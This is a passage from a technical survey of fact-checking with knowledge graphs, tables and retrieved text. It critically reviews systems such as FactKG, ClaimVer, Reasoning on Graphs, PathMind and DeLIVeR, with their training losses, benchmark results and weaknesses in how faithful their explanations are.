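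Most systems then turn the triples into text. *KG-GPT* (2023), for example, writes them as bracketed lists beside the claim so that an ordinary language model can judge it. Other systems keep the graph structure and process it with a graph neural network, which passes information between connected entities.

Suppose the graph has no triple that places Alder in a country. The search then finds no path from Acme to France, although the claim is true. A system with only the labels "supported" and "refuted" may treat the gap as a refutation, while one with a third label can return "not enough information". A language model may also fill the gap from parametric knowledge. In each case, a reader who sees the retrieved triples can tell that the path stops at Alder.

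A wrongly linked entity is harder to notice. Suppose the linker picks another company called Acme, whose founder, Jonas, was born in Ghent. The system retrieves a complete path through Jonas and Ghent to Belgium, and the judge refutes the claim. Every triple is in the graph, and each step follows from the one before. To catch the error, the reader has to check which Acme the path starts from, so the trace needs to include a description or identifier for each entity.

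### What a path shows and what it leaves out

*FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is often unclear how text evidence leads to a verdict, while a graph can express the reasoning as rules about entities and relations. The rule for the Acme claim is that someone founded Acme, that person was born in some place, and that place is in France. A program can test each condition and report any that fail.

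The names of the relations matter, because a path can connect two entities without supporting the claim. For example, Acme might have an office in France, which would give a shorter path to that country. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes an early method that gave less weight to paths through generic entities, which have many connections, and a later method that also compared the relations with the claim's wording.

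A path also leaves out dates and sources. The triple (Alder, city in, France) cannot settle the claim if Alder belonged to another country when Mira was born. Readers also need the source, because graphs can be wrong. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKGV* that graphs that programs build from large text collections contain errors from unreliable sources and faulty extraction.

Some of this loss is avoidable, because a graph can store sources and dates alongside its facts, even if the system passes only the triple to the judge. *FactNet* (2026) describes evidence that keeps a pointer to a sentence, a table cell or a field in a Wikipedia infobox, so a reader can check the original wording.

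### FactKG

FactKG contains about 108,000 claims to check against DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues started with sentences that experts had written to express DBpedia triples. They made most refuted claims by replacing an entity with another of the same type, or a relation with a compatible one. Two reviewers examined 1,000 of these altered claims and agreed that 99.4% were refuted. The team also rewrote many claims in a conversational style.

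In the first system, one model predicted which relations were relevant and another predicted how many steps to follow. A program then looked for a matching path from one entity in the claim to another. If it found none, it chose a path at random. A trained classifier then read the claim and the paths. Kim and colleagues call this evidence "fully interpretable" because readers can see from it why the model reached its verdict. But the path shown for a refuted claim may have been chosen at random, and a readable path does not show that the classifier relied on it.

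Opsahl (2024), in *Fact or Fiction?*, removed the path prediction and gave BERT, a small language model from 2018, every triple that contains a linked entity. BERT had been trained on FactKG claims with the same kind of evidence, and its test accuracy was 93.49%. When Opsahl kept only triples with both ends in the claim, about half the training and validation claims had no evidence, and test accuracy was 79.64%. A graph neural network given the larger set of triples scored 78.08%, but it used fixed encodings of the entities and relations to save computation, so the comparison does not show whether text is the better format.

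*DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a general model with 8 billion parameters that was not trained on FactKG. The model selects relevant triples, writes arguments for and against the claim, and assigns each side a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidences differ by less than 0.5, the system searches again from newly found entities, for up to five rounds. A further model call compares the best arguments and gives the verdict.

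The table compares the accuracy of these systems with that of a BERT model that Kim and colleagues trained on the claims alone. All figures are percentages.

| Type of claim | Example from FactKG | Claim only | Predicted paths (2023) | All neighbouring triples (2024) | Repeated search (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop: one triple | AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft. | 69.64 | 83.23 | 97.40 | 94.44 |
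| Conjunction: several triples | AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella which was built by Meyer Werft. | 63.31 | 77.68 | 97.51 | 87.58 |
| Existence: some triple with this relation | Meyer Werft had a parent company. | 61.84 | 81.61 | 97.31 | 95.23 |
| Multi-hop: a path through an unnamed entity | AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg. | 70.06 | 68.84 | 80.32 | 77.28 |
| Negation | AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft in Papenburg. | 63.62 | 79.41 | 92.54 | 88.89 |
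| All | | 65.20 | 77.65 | 93.49 | 88.12 |

Li and colleagues call their result the state of the art, although Opsahl's trained model had scored higher two years earlier. The closer rival to Li and colleagues' system, which has GPT-4o write a small search program for each claim after seeing 12 examples, scored 86.82%.

Every system that used evidence did worst on multi-hop claims, although paths should help most with these. Opsahl's claim-only model already reached 73.28% accuracy on them, so adding triples gained only 7 points, compared with about 30 on one-hop claims. Much of the accuracy on multi-hop claims may therefore come from patterns in their wording or from parametric knowledge.

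The system by Li and colleagues leaves a more informative trace than a single path because a reader can see how the model's confidence scores change when a new triple arrives. One claim was that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, "where one of the languages spoken is French". The first search found that he was born in Canada, and the model gave confidences of 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against it. The second search found that French is a language of Canada, and the confidences became 0.95 and 0.10. However, the model generates these scores itself, and after the first search it counted the missing language fact as a reason to refute the claim.

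Treating missing evidence this way suits FactKG, which has no label for "not enough information". For its simplest claims, "supported" means that the triple exists. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) objects that systems like this one assume the graph contains the evidence, which is rarely true for new or obscure claims. FactKG's facts also come from a 2015 version of DBpedia. A high score therefore measures how well a system reads a graph known to cover the claim, but doesn't show how it would handle a claim outside the graph.

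### ClaimVer

Real text often contains several claims, some true and some false. *ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) splits a text into claims and attaches triples to each. It first replaces expressions such as "he" with the names they refer to, then links the names to Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. It searches outward from all the linked entities at once, one step at a time, until paths meet. The search allows at most three steps between two entities and at most four paths, because looser limits brought in less relevant triples. The Acme path has three steps, so it would be within the limit.

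A language model reads the text with the retrieved triples and returns four things for each claim:

1. the exact span of text that contains the claim
2. a label equivalent to supported, refuted or not enough information
3. the relevant triples
4. a written rationale

An interface can then colour the span by its label and display the evidence next to it. It also lists the linked entities with their identifiers and descriptions, which could help a reader notice a link to the wrong Acme. The model writes the label before the triples and rationale, so the triples and rationale may justify a label it has already chosen.

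Language models can invent evidence, so a program checks that the listed triples exist and that the span matches the original text. This rules out made-up triples but not bad reasoning. In one published example, the claim is that Airbus is based in Blagnac, a suburb of Toulouse in France. The model labelled it supported and cited three triples: one Airbus company is in France, another has its headquarters in Toulouse, and Blagnac is in France. All three can pass the check, but none shows that Airbus is in Blagnac or that Blagnac is a suburb of Toulouse, although according to the rationale they confirm the latter. Dammu and colleagues acknowledge that validating the reasoning remains an open problem.

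The system also calculates an attribution score for the whole text. For each claim i, it first measures how closely the triples match the claim:

mᵢ = 0.5 × semantic similarity + 0.5 × share of the claim's entities found in the triples

It multiplies this match by a value cᵢ, which depends on the label:

| Label | cᵢ |
|---|---|
| Supported | 2 |
| Not enough information, with relevant triples | 1 |
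| Not enough information, without triples | 0 |
| Refuted | −1 |

The published formula adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

x = Σᵢ mᵢ · cᵢ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−γx)), with γ = 3 if x is negative and γ = 1 otherwise

The larger γ makes the score fall faster when refuted claims dominate. In the examples with several claims, the reported scores fit the formula much better if x is the average over the claims rather than the sum. One text, for instance, describes Crater Lake as the main feature of Crater Lake National Park and as famous for its blue colour. The first claim is labelled supported with a match of 0.942, and the second has no triples. The sum is 2 × 0.942 = 1.884, which gives a score of 0.868, but the reported score is 0.719, which is what the average gives.

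Either version can hide an error. Suppose a text contains one supported and one refuted claim, each with a match of 0.8. The average is (1.6 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.4, and the score is 0.60. A text with no relevant triples scores 0.50, so the text with a refuted claim ranks higher. A close match also doesn't prove a claim. The triple behind the 0.942 shows only that Crater Lake is in the park, not that it is the main feature. The score may be useful for sorting large numbers of texts, but a reader needs the labels and triples for each claim.

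To train the model, Dammu and colleagues took answers from a collection of questions about Wikipedia, discarded the questions, and had GPT-4 produce the spans, labels, triples and rationales. They checked the output by hand and removed poor examples. The training set has 3,400 texts with 5,342 claims, and the test set has 1,000 texts with 1,677 claims. Of the test claims, 64% are labelled as not having enough information.

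The study trained eight open models with 2 billion to 10.7 billion parameters. The largest produced spans that exactly matched the reference for 1,031 of the 1,677 test claims, and its labels on those claims were 89.23% accurate. The smallest matched the reference for 895 claims and was 77.09% accurate on them. The accuracy figures exclude unmatched spans, which are not necessarily errors because a different way of splitting a sentence can be equally valid. The reference labels came from GPT-4, so the results largely measure how well small models reproduce a larger model's checked output.

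### DBpedia first, then the web

When a knowledge graph lacks the evidence to settle a claim, a system can search elsewhere. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with DBpedia. It collects triples that contain an entity from the claim and gives the five most relevant to a judge. If the judge returns "supported" or "refuted", the process ends. Otherwise, a language model rewrites the claim as three to five web queries, and a judge reads the five best snippets. One configuration needed web search for about 23% of claims.

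The best version reached an F1 score of 0.93 on 1,000 FEVER claims labelled supported or refuted. The results for versions built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, show what each source contributed:

| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| DBpedia only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| DBpedia, then web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |

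The graph gave precise verdicts but missed many claims. Adding it to web search raised F1 by less than one point. With a smaller classifier evaluating the triples, the combined system scored only 0.859, below web search alone. A wrong verdict from the graph stage ends the process before web search can correct it.

When evidence from DBpedia is enough to decide a claim, the trace contains the numbered triples and one sentence that cites them. For "Arya Stark was created by George R. R. Martin", it shows Arya_Stark → creator → George_R._R._Martin, which a reader can check quickly. But for a claim that *Black Mirror* is a British science fiction series about modern society, the path is Black_Mirror → Abstract. The evidence is the abstract's prose, so the reader has no chain of facts to follow.

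When the system uses the web, the trace records the change of source and cites a snippet. One claim was that Eric Trump's father "is banned from ever becoming president". DBpedia did not settle it, and the web search found a 2024 news sentence that called Donald Trump president-elect. The judge refuted the claim on the grounds that a president-elect must be eligible. The snippet includes context that a triple would lack, but the reader has to accept the extra inference from president-elect to eligibility.

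The published web prompt also does not allow the answer "not enough information", so the judge must label a claim supported or refuted even when the snippets are inconclusive. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not handle claims with insufficient evidence properly, and its accuracy on FEVER fell to 70.2% when they included all three labels. They argue that many of FEVER's "not enough information" labels are doubtful. They selected 150 claims with that label for which the system consistently found evidence, and in over 70% of cases at least one of two annotators considered the evidence sufficient. However, the annotators often disagreed, and the result cannot be applied to every claim with that label because of how the 150 were selected.

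### Tables

Tables organise facts by row and column instead of by named relation. A cell containing "1998" means little without its headings, so a useful trace must include them. *FEVEROUS* (2021) introduced a dataset of claims whose evidence may be Wikipedia sentences, table cells or both. Its baseline system retrieved both kinds and did better than versions restricted to one, but it scored only 0.18 on a measure that requires the right verdict and complete evidence.

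Checking a claim against a large database may require combining many records rather than reading a single cell. For example, to check a claim that half of Acme's shops are in France, a system has to count rows. *ClaimDB* (2026) contains 53,368 claims, each paired with a database that has on average 11 tables and 4.6 million records. A database of that size would be far too long to write out as text in a readable evidence packet. A system can query the database instead, but then readers need to see the query as well as the result.

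### When a graph helps the search

In the graph-based fact-checkers above, the judge reads the triples. Other systems build a graph from a collection of documents and use it only to find passages. HippoRAG2, for example, looks up entities related to the question and retrieves the passages connected to them, and the model then answers from the text of those passages. A reader can use the graph to see why the search found a passage, but has to check the passage itself as evidence.

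*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer et al., 2025) compared these approaches on question answering, using the same language model to write the answers. The table gives F1 scores for two datasets, one with mostly single-fact questions and one with questions that require several facts.

| What the model reads | Single fact | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 34.28 | 25.02 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.27 | 42.60 |
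| Passages found with a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.03 | 63.01 |
| Passages found by ordinary embedding search | 64.78 | 60.04 |

Triples did poorly partly because the graphs were incomplete. A language model had extracted the graphs from the documents, and they contained only about 66% of the answers' entities. A fact-checker that relies on such a graph would miss evidence present in the original text. Better extraction helps. Another graph method improved when Han and colleagues built its graph with a stronger model.

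Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, also found that the benefit of graphs depends on the question. On single-fact questions about novels, ordinary search with reranking reached 60.92% accuracy and the graph-based HippoRAG2 reached 60.14%. On questions that required connecting several facts, HippoRAG2 reached 53.38%, compared with 42.93% for ordinary search. Its lead was only about three points on the harder questions about medical guidelines. Some graph methods did worse than ordinary search even on these harder questions.

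Graph search can also bring in more irrelevant text. For the harder questions about novels, an earlier version of HippoRAG found 87.91% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.47% for ordinary search with reranking, but its relevance score was lower (58.75 against 82.08). Prompt length varies greatly between designs. HippoRAG2's prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to ordinary search, while one method that summarises whole groups of entities used over 330,000.

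These results come from answering questions, and results for checking claims may differ. The Acme claim names both ends of the path, whereas the question "Where was Acme's founder born?" names only one. That could make path search easier for claims, but it also makes a system more likely to look for any connection between the two names. Missing evidence is also a risk. In tests by Han and colleagues, ordinary search led to a correct refusal on 96% of questions that the documents could not answer, compared with 86% for HippoRAG2 and 19% for a method that retrieved broad summaries of the graph. A fact-checker using those summaries might give a confident verdict when it should return "not enough information".

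## Training models to use structured knowledge

A fact-checking system can retrieve the right triples or table and still give the wrong verdict if its language model misinterprets them. Most models learn mainly from prose, where grammar shows how facts relate. A triple has almost no grammar, and a table loses its layout when converted to text. Researchers have therefore trained models on structured evidence, and some describe the results as more faithful and interpretable. Most of their experiments measure how often the answers are right, so they don't show whether the models used the evidence to reach them.

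### What untrained models get wrong

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StructLM*, tested GPT-3.5 on 18 tasks that use tables, databases or knowledge graphs. It averaged 39.5, compared with 74.9 for the best specialised system on each task. The models received each table as running text. A small table of Acme's shops would look roughly like this:

`col : country | shops row 1 : France | 12 row 2 : Belgium | 9`

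To check whether Acme has more shops in France than in Belgium, a model must use the separators to match each number to its country.

The team then trained open models on 1.1 million examples, a mixture of structured data and general instructions. The table shows accuracy for two 7-billion-parameter base models on three datasets of claims about tables.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama, before → after | Mistral, before → after |
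|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | 62.4 | 0.0 → 80.8 | 25.7 → 84.6 |
| FEVEROUS | 57.8 | 58.4 → 84.4 | 73.2 → 85.9 |
| InfoTabs (absent from the training data) | 46.9 | 40.2 → 55.3 | 49.1 → 47.2 |

CodeLlama scored 0.0 on TabFact, probably because it gave its answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. TabFact has two labels, so random guessing would score about 50, and misreading tables can't explain a score of 0.0. Zhuang and colleagues warn that low scores without training may hide useful abilities.

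The InfoTabs results support the same conclusion, because the dataset has three answer options that did not appear in the models' training data. A model trained only on structured data scored 38.0. The score rose to 62.35 when general instructions made up half of the training examples. The general instruction examples contain no tables, so they more likely taught the model to follow unfamiliar instructions than to read tables.

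Some of the improvement seems to come from better reading. Training on 11 table tasks together raised the average on the three datasets to 80.81, from 75.46 for models trained on one task each. Combining tables with knowledge graphs raised scores by only about a point in two smaller tests. Larger models did slightly better, as the 34-billion-parameter model averaged 72.6 across the 18 training tasks and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.1. The models still had difficulty selecting values. On a financial question about the ratio of two figures in a table, the 13-billion-parameter model wrote a formula with the row names instead of their numbers.

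### An instruction-tuning example

For the Acme claim, one training example could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the triples support the claim. Answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". |
| Evidence | (Mira, founded, Acme); (Mira, born in, Alder); (Alder, city in, France) |
| Claim | The founder of Acme was born in France. |
| Desired response | supported |

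Training adjusts the model to make the desired response more probable. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Instruction Tuning Large Language Models on Graphs*, give the usual loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | prompt, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the response, and the prompt contains everything above the response in the table. If the response is the single token "supported", the loss is 1.39 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.25 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

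The loss depends only on the response, so it also falls if the model recalls where Mira was born or learns that claims worded like this one are usually true. Developers can make such shortcuts less useful by adding variants of the same example. The desired response becomes "not enough information" if the third triple is removed, and "refuted" if it is replaced with (Alder, city in, Belgium). The claim is the same in all three versions, so the model has to use the evidence to get them all right.

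Zhu and colleagues blocked one shortcut in another way. They trained models on questions about networks of products and academic papers, and replaced every name with a label such as "product11". Parametric knowledge about a product was then useless. They also compared three ways of writing the graph: ordinary sentences, a graph-drawing language called DOT, and JSON, a common data format that groups facts under headings. In JSON, the Acme evidence might be:

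`{"Mira": {"founded": "Acme", "born in": "Alder"}, "Alder": {"city in": "France"}}`

JSON gave the best results across the tuned models. These models improved on many kinds of questions that were not in their training data, but they overfitted on simple counting and were poor at predicting missing links. The counting problem matters more for fact-checking, since a fact-checker should report a missing link rather than guess it.

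### Reasoning on Graphs

In these experiments, the model received evidence that had already been selected. In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one model to both select and read the evidence, and later systems have built on their method. Luo, Li and colleagues tested the method only on question answering, so their results do not show how well it would check claims.

For the question "In which country was the founder of Acme born?", the method has three steps:

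1. The model proposes a relation path, such as founded by → born in → city in. The path contains no names, so the model can propose it without knowing who founded Acme.
2. A program starts at Acme and follows the proposed relations through the graph, first to Mira, then to Alder, then to France.
3. The model reads the question and the completed paths, and answers.

The search in step 2 is breadth-first, so it extends every open path by one relation before going further. If Acme had two founders, the program would follow both. It skips triples whose relation differs from the next one in the plan, and it returns nothing if the graph has no match. In the experiments, the model proposed three relation paths per question and read everything the search returned. Anyone with the graph can repeat step 2 and get the same paths.

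### The two training losses

The method resembles the original RAG formula, with relation paths in place of passages:

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

Here q is the question, a is the answer, G is the graph, and z is a relation path. P(z | q) is the probability that the model proposes path z, and P(a | q, z, G) is the probability of the answer given what the search finds along that path.

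There are too many possible paths to add up. During training, however, the answer is known, so Luo and colleagues can concentrate on paths that reach it. Let Q(z) be a set of weights over those paths that adds up to 1. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(z) leaves the sum unchanged:

log P(a | q, G) = log Σ_z Q(z) · [P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q) / Q(z)]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of a weighted average. This is never smaller than the weighted average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality, so:

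log P(a | q, G) ≥ Σ_z Q(z) log P(a | q, z, G) − Σ_z Q(z) log [Q(z) / P(z | q)]

Training increases the right-hand side, using one loss derived from each sum. The first sum grows when the model answers correctly from the paths. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks when the model generates paths in the proportions given by Q.

For the planning loss, the team gives equal weight to every shortest path between the question's entity and the answer, and no weight to any other path. If Z* is the set of shortest paths and |Z*| is their number, Q(z) is 1/|Z*| for each of them. The part of the second sum that contains only Q is then a constant, which training can ignore. What remains is:

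L_plan = −(1/|Z*|) Σ_{z in Z*} log P(z | q)

The model writes a path one relation at a time, so P(z | q) is the product of the probabilities it gives each relation. If it gives the three relations in the Acme path probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the path has a probability of 0.36. If there is no other shortest path, the loss is −log 0.36 = 1.02.

The retrieval-reasoning loss comes from the first sum. The team samples K of the shortest paths and assumes that each contributes independently to the answer. The logarithms for single paths then add up to one logarithm for the whole set Z*_K, apart from a constant factor:

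L_reason = −log P(a | q, Z*_K, G)

This is again the instruction-tuning loss, with the completed paths as evidence and the answer as the desired response. In practice, the prompt lists all the paths together, so the model can combine them despite the independence assumption. The same model learns both tasks from about 216,000 planning examples and 30,000 answering examples.

Neither loss requires the model to reason along a path. The planning loss rewards any path that reaches the answer, regardless of what its relations mean. The retrieval-reasoning loss falls whenever the answer becomes more probable, even if the model is using memorized information instead of the path. Every path in the answering examples also ends at a correct answer, so the model can often answer correctly by copying the last entity.

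### Results and ablations

Luo and colleagues used two sets of questions about Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. WebQSP questions need one or two steps, and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) need up to four. The main measure, Hits@1, is the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer is correct. All four rows below use LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
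|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no paths | 64.37 | 34.60 |
| Trained on the questions and answers | 73.89 | 53.49 |
| Untrained, with paths from the trained planner | 74.20 | 56.41 |
| Full method | 85.75 | 62.65 |

The best earlier results in the comparison were 82.1 on WebQSP and 55.7 on CWQ. Ordinary training on questions and answers accounts for 9.5 of the 21.4 points gained on WebQSP and 18.9 of the 28.1 points gained on CWQ.

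In the third row, the untrained model received well-chosen paths and did slightly better than the one trained on questions and answers, which suggests that untrained models can make some use of triples. GPT-3.5 also improved from 66.77 to 81.51 on WebQSP when it received these paths. Much of the benefit therefore comes from selecting a few relevant paths, and training the model that reads them adds to it.

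The team also removed parts of the method. This table gives the F1 scores:

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.81 | 56.17 |
| No paths | 49.69 | 33.76 |
| Every entity at the end of a path counts as an answer | 49.56 | 22.26 |
| The most frequent end points count as answers | 47.96 | 26.52 |

On WebQSP, returning every end point found 79.85% of the correct answers, but only 46.90% of the returned entities were correct. The trained reader found slightly fewer correct answers, 75.84%, but raised precision to 74.77%. Long paths remained difficult, with F1 on CWQ falling from 62.88 for one-step questions to 37.82 for questions with three or more steps.

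### Paths that connect without explaining

Luo and colleagues call their method faithful because its paths exist in the graph. To measure this, they counted how many correct answers the retrieved paths reached, which is a measure of retrieval. Wallat and colleagues use a definition of faithfulness that also requires the evidence to have influenced the answer.

Training on shortest paths can also teach the planner the wrong relation. If Acme has an office in France, that one-step connection is shorter than the path through Mira and Alder. The planner then learns to look up offices when someone asks about a founder's birthplace, and the correct path is not in its training data for that question. Other examples will outweigh such coincidences if they are rare and varied, but some are common. Asked where Edgar Allan Poe died, the trained planner included place of birth among its three proposals.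 This may be because many people die in the town where they were born, so the path often reaches the right answer in training.

One of the published examples of "faithful and interpretable reasoning" has the same weakness. Asked which time zone Louisiana is in, the model correctly answered Central Time. It explained that Alexandria contains Louisiana, Alexandria is in the United States, and the United States is in the Central Time Zone. But Alexandria is a city in Louisiana, and the United States has several time zones, so the same reasoning would put California in Central Time.

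Another example asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The search returned two paths:

- 1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena_stadium → Busch Stadium
- 1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena_stadium → Roger Dean Stadium

The model chose Busch Stadium, the expected answer, and cited the first path. But the relations in the paths are identical, so the model must have based its choice on something else, probably parametric knowledge about the two stadiums. The paths also have no dates. GPT-3.5 named Sportsman's Park, the team's ground in 1946, and the researchers present this answer as a hallucination.

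The model learned to write explanations from a questionable source. The team gave ChatGPT 2,000 questions with their paths and correct answers, asked it to explain each answer, and trained the model on those explanations. Because ChatGPT had the correct answers when it wrote them, this training may produce clear prose, but it can also teach the model to rationalize answers after the fact.

### Preference training over paths

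*PathMind* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses misleading connections. In its example, the question is which company competes with Amazon. One path reaches the right answer, Walmart, through a shared partner, Google, but that connection suggests cooperation. A path through investment in retail gives a better reason.

One system collects the part of a knowledge graph within three steps of the question's entities. A graph neural network then scores each entity by adding two estimates, one of how well the path so far fits the question and one of how much further the search must go. The system keeps the three best entities at each step, and a language model learns to answer from the resulting paths.

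A second round of training uses direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour one output over another:

L = −log σ(β [log(M(w) / M₀(w)) − log(M(l) / M₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred set of paths and l is the less preferred set. M is the probability that the current model would write a given set, and M₀ is that probability before this round of training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start, M equals M₀ and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.626.

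The scoring network selected the preferred paths, and the others come from the rest of the retrieved graph. Nobody judged which paths gave a good reason. The scoring network had learned from correct answers, so a path counts as important because it leads to a correct answer. This round also trains the model to write paths, whereas at test time it reads paths that the scoring network selected.

Both the preference round and the selected paths improved accuracy. Hits@1 was 89.5 on WebQSP and 70.7 on CWQ, compared with 87.1 and 67.2 without the preference round, and 85.4 and 66.2 with shortest paths in place of the selected ones. However, Liu and colleagues used the newer Llama 3.1 as their main model. With Llama 2, the system scored 86.4 and 65.2, only about 0.7 and 2.6 points above *Reasoning on Graphs*. The clearest gain for a reader is having less evidence to inspect. On WebQSP, the input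 averaged 216 tokens, compared with 521 for *Reasoning on Graphs*.

### Training the questions for a fact-checker

*DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) verifies claims by training a planner to write questions about them. A program matches the questions to items in a knowledge graph by similarity of meaning. A separate language model, used without further training, then reads the results and gives the verdict.

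The planner learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. For each claim it writes eight sets of questions. Each set i receives a reward Rᵢ, and training compares it with the others:

advantage of set i = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Sets with a positive advantage become more probable. Other researchers reward search agents for correct answers, but here the reward has three parts:

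R = 0.15 × format + 0.60 × variety + 0.25 × accuracy

Format is 1 if the output has the required layout. Variety is the share of desired question types that the set covers. These types include "who", "when" and a search for contradictions. Accuracy is 1 if an automatic judge accepts the retrieved evidence as correct for the claim.

These weights can favour the wrong questions. A set of questions that covers all the desired types but retrieves unusable evidence earns 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75, while a set that covers half the types and retrieves good evidence earns 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.70. For the Acme claim, two precise questions about the founder and her birthplace could score lower than a varied list that misses both. A set that is both varied and accurate earns 1.0, so training still gives some reward for finding good evidence.

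With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system reached F1 scores of 83.73 on LIAR (a collection of political claims), 84.57 on FEVER and 79.70 on PolitiFact claims. HippoRAG2, the strongest competitor, scored about 10 points lower on each. The researchers had reduced the labels to real and fake. Always answering "real" on LIAR would be right about 72% of the time, because that share of its claims was real. The trained system was right 83.09% of the time.

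Nguyen and colleagues did not test the same system with an untrained planner, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Some of the improvement could come from splitting the claim into questions, or from the graph. Their only ablation varied the number of questions, and four worked best. GPT-4 had built the graphs from each dataset's own evidence, so searching them was much easier than searching the open web.

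They also examined 200 PolitiFact claims that the system got wrong. In 48% of these cases the evidence did not fit the questions, and in 34% the questions left out an important part of the claim. Some cases had more than one fault. The paper describes the result as "exposing every inference step", but the trace shows only the questions and the retrieved facts, not how the verdict model used them.

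### Training on text evidence

Similar training with ordinary text gives a useful comparison, because one study trained models with and without evidence. Cheung and Lam (2023), in *FactLLaMA*, combined an instruction, search results and a claim, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to produce the verdict. They removed results from fact-checking sites. The table gives F1 on claims from Snopes, with three labels, and from PolitiFact, with six:

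| Version | Snopes claims (RAWFC) | PolitiFact claims (LIAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.264 | 0.122 |
| Trained without evidence | 0.538 | 0.300 |
| Trained with evidence | 0.557 | 0.304 |

The model achieved about 94% of the total gain on the Snopes claims, and 97% on the PolitiFact claims, without any evidence. It could have learned the labels, their frequencies, or wording that tends to go with false claims. The search results may also have been poor, so evidence could still be useful. But the higher score of the version trained with evidence is only a weak sign that it relied on that evidence.

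*Entailed Opinion Matters* (Kumar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the evidence sentences supplied with the same two collections. Training directly on those sentences gave F1 scores of up to 0.66 on the Snopes claims and 0.30 on the PolitiFact claims. In the best method, a language model sorted the sentences into those supporting the claim and those refuting it, and wrote a justification for each side. A smaller model then learned to judge the claim from the two justifications. This raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.54, and removing either justification lowered them.

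The final model in that method never reads the evidence. When a claim had no evidence on one side, the language model wrote the justification for that side from parametric knowledge, so a reader cannot assume that both justifications come from the listed sentences. The quality of the justifications also depended heavily on which model wrote them. On the Snopes claims, the same small model scored 0.88 with justifications from Llama and 0.49 with justifications from Gemma, another open model.

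Training can change the written explanation as well as the label. Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024), in *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write short justifications from retrieved fact-check articles. They used about 200 examples for each of three styles of claim: journalistic, social-media and emotional. Higher is better on all four measures:

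| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference justification (BARTScore) | −2.73 | −2.59 |
| Similarity to the retrieved article (BARTScore) | −1.89 | −2.08 |
| Word overlap with the retrieved article | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Consistency with the retrieved article (SummaC) | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Russo and colleagues conclude in their introduction that training brought the justifications closer to the reference but made them less faithful to the article. Their measures only partly support this. After training, the justifications did worse on two of the three comparisons with the article but better on consistency, the one that most directly tests for contradictions. The untrained model had often copied phrases from the article, which raises word overlap without making a justification more accurate.

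Three evaluators compared justifications for 72 claims. They usually found the untrained model's text more informative, while the trained model's text better matched the emotional tone of the claim. The reference justifications used in training may explain why the trained model's text was less informative. Full Fact, the British organisation that wrote them, published them next to complete articles, so they could be brief. A model trained to imitate them learns to leave out details that a reader without the article would need.

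### Accuracy, evidence quality and use

Most of these studies report better answers, but far fewer evaluate the evidence. The last column of the table lists any test relevant to whether the model used that evidence.

| Study | What improved | Measure of evidence or explanation quality | Test related to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Accuracy on tables and graphs | None | None |
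| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy on graph questions | None | Anonymous names limit recall from memory |
| Luo and colleagues | Accuracy on questions | Correct answers reached by the paths | Missing and random paths |
| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy on questions, shorter input | None beyond answer accuracy | Random paths |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Verdict accuracy | Retrieval faults in wrong cases | None |
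| Cheung and Lam | Verdict accuracy | None | Separate model trained without evidence |
| Kumar and colleagues | Verdict accuracy | Ratings of the justifications by language models | Training without one justification |
| Russo and colleagues | Similarity to reference text | Consistency and overlap with the article | None |

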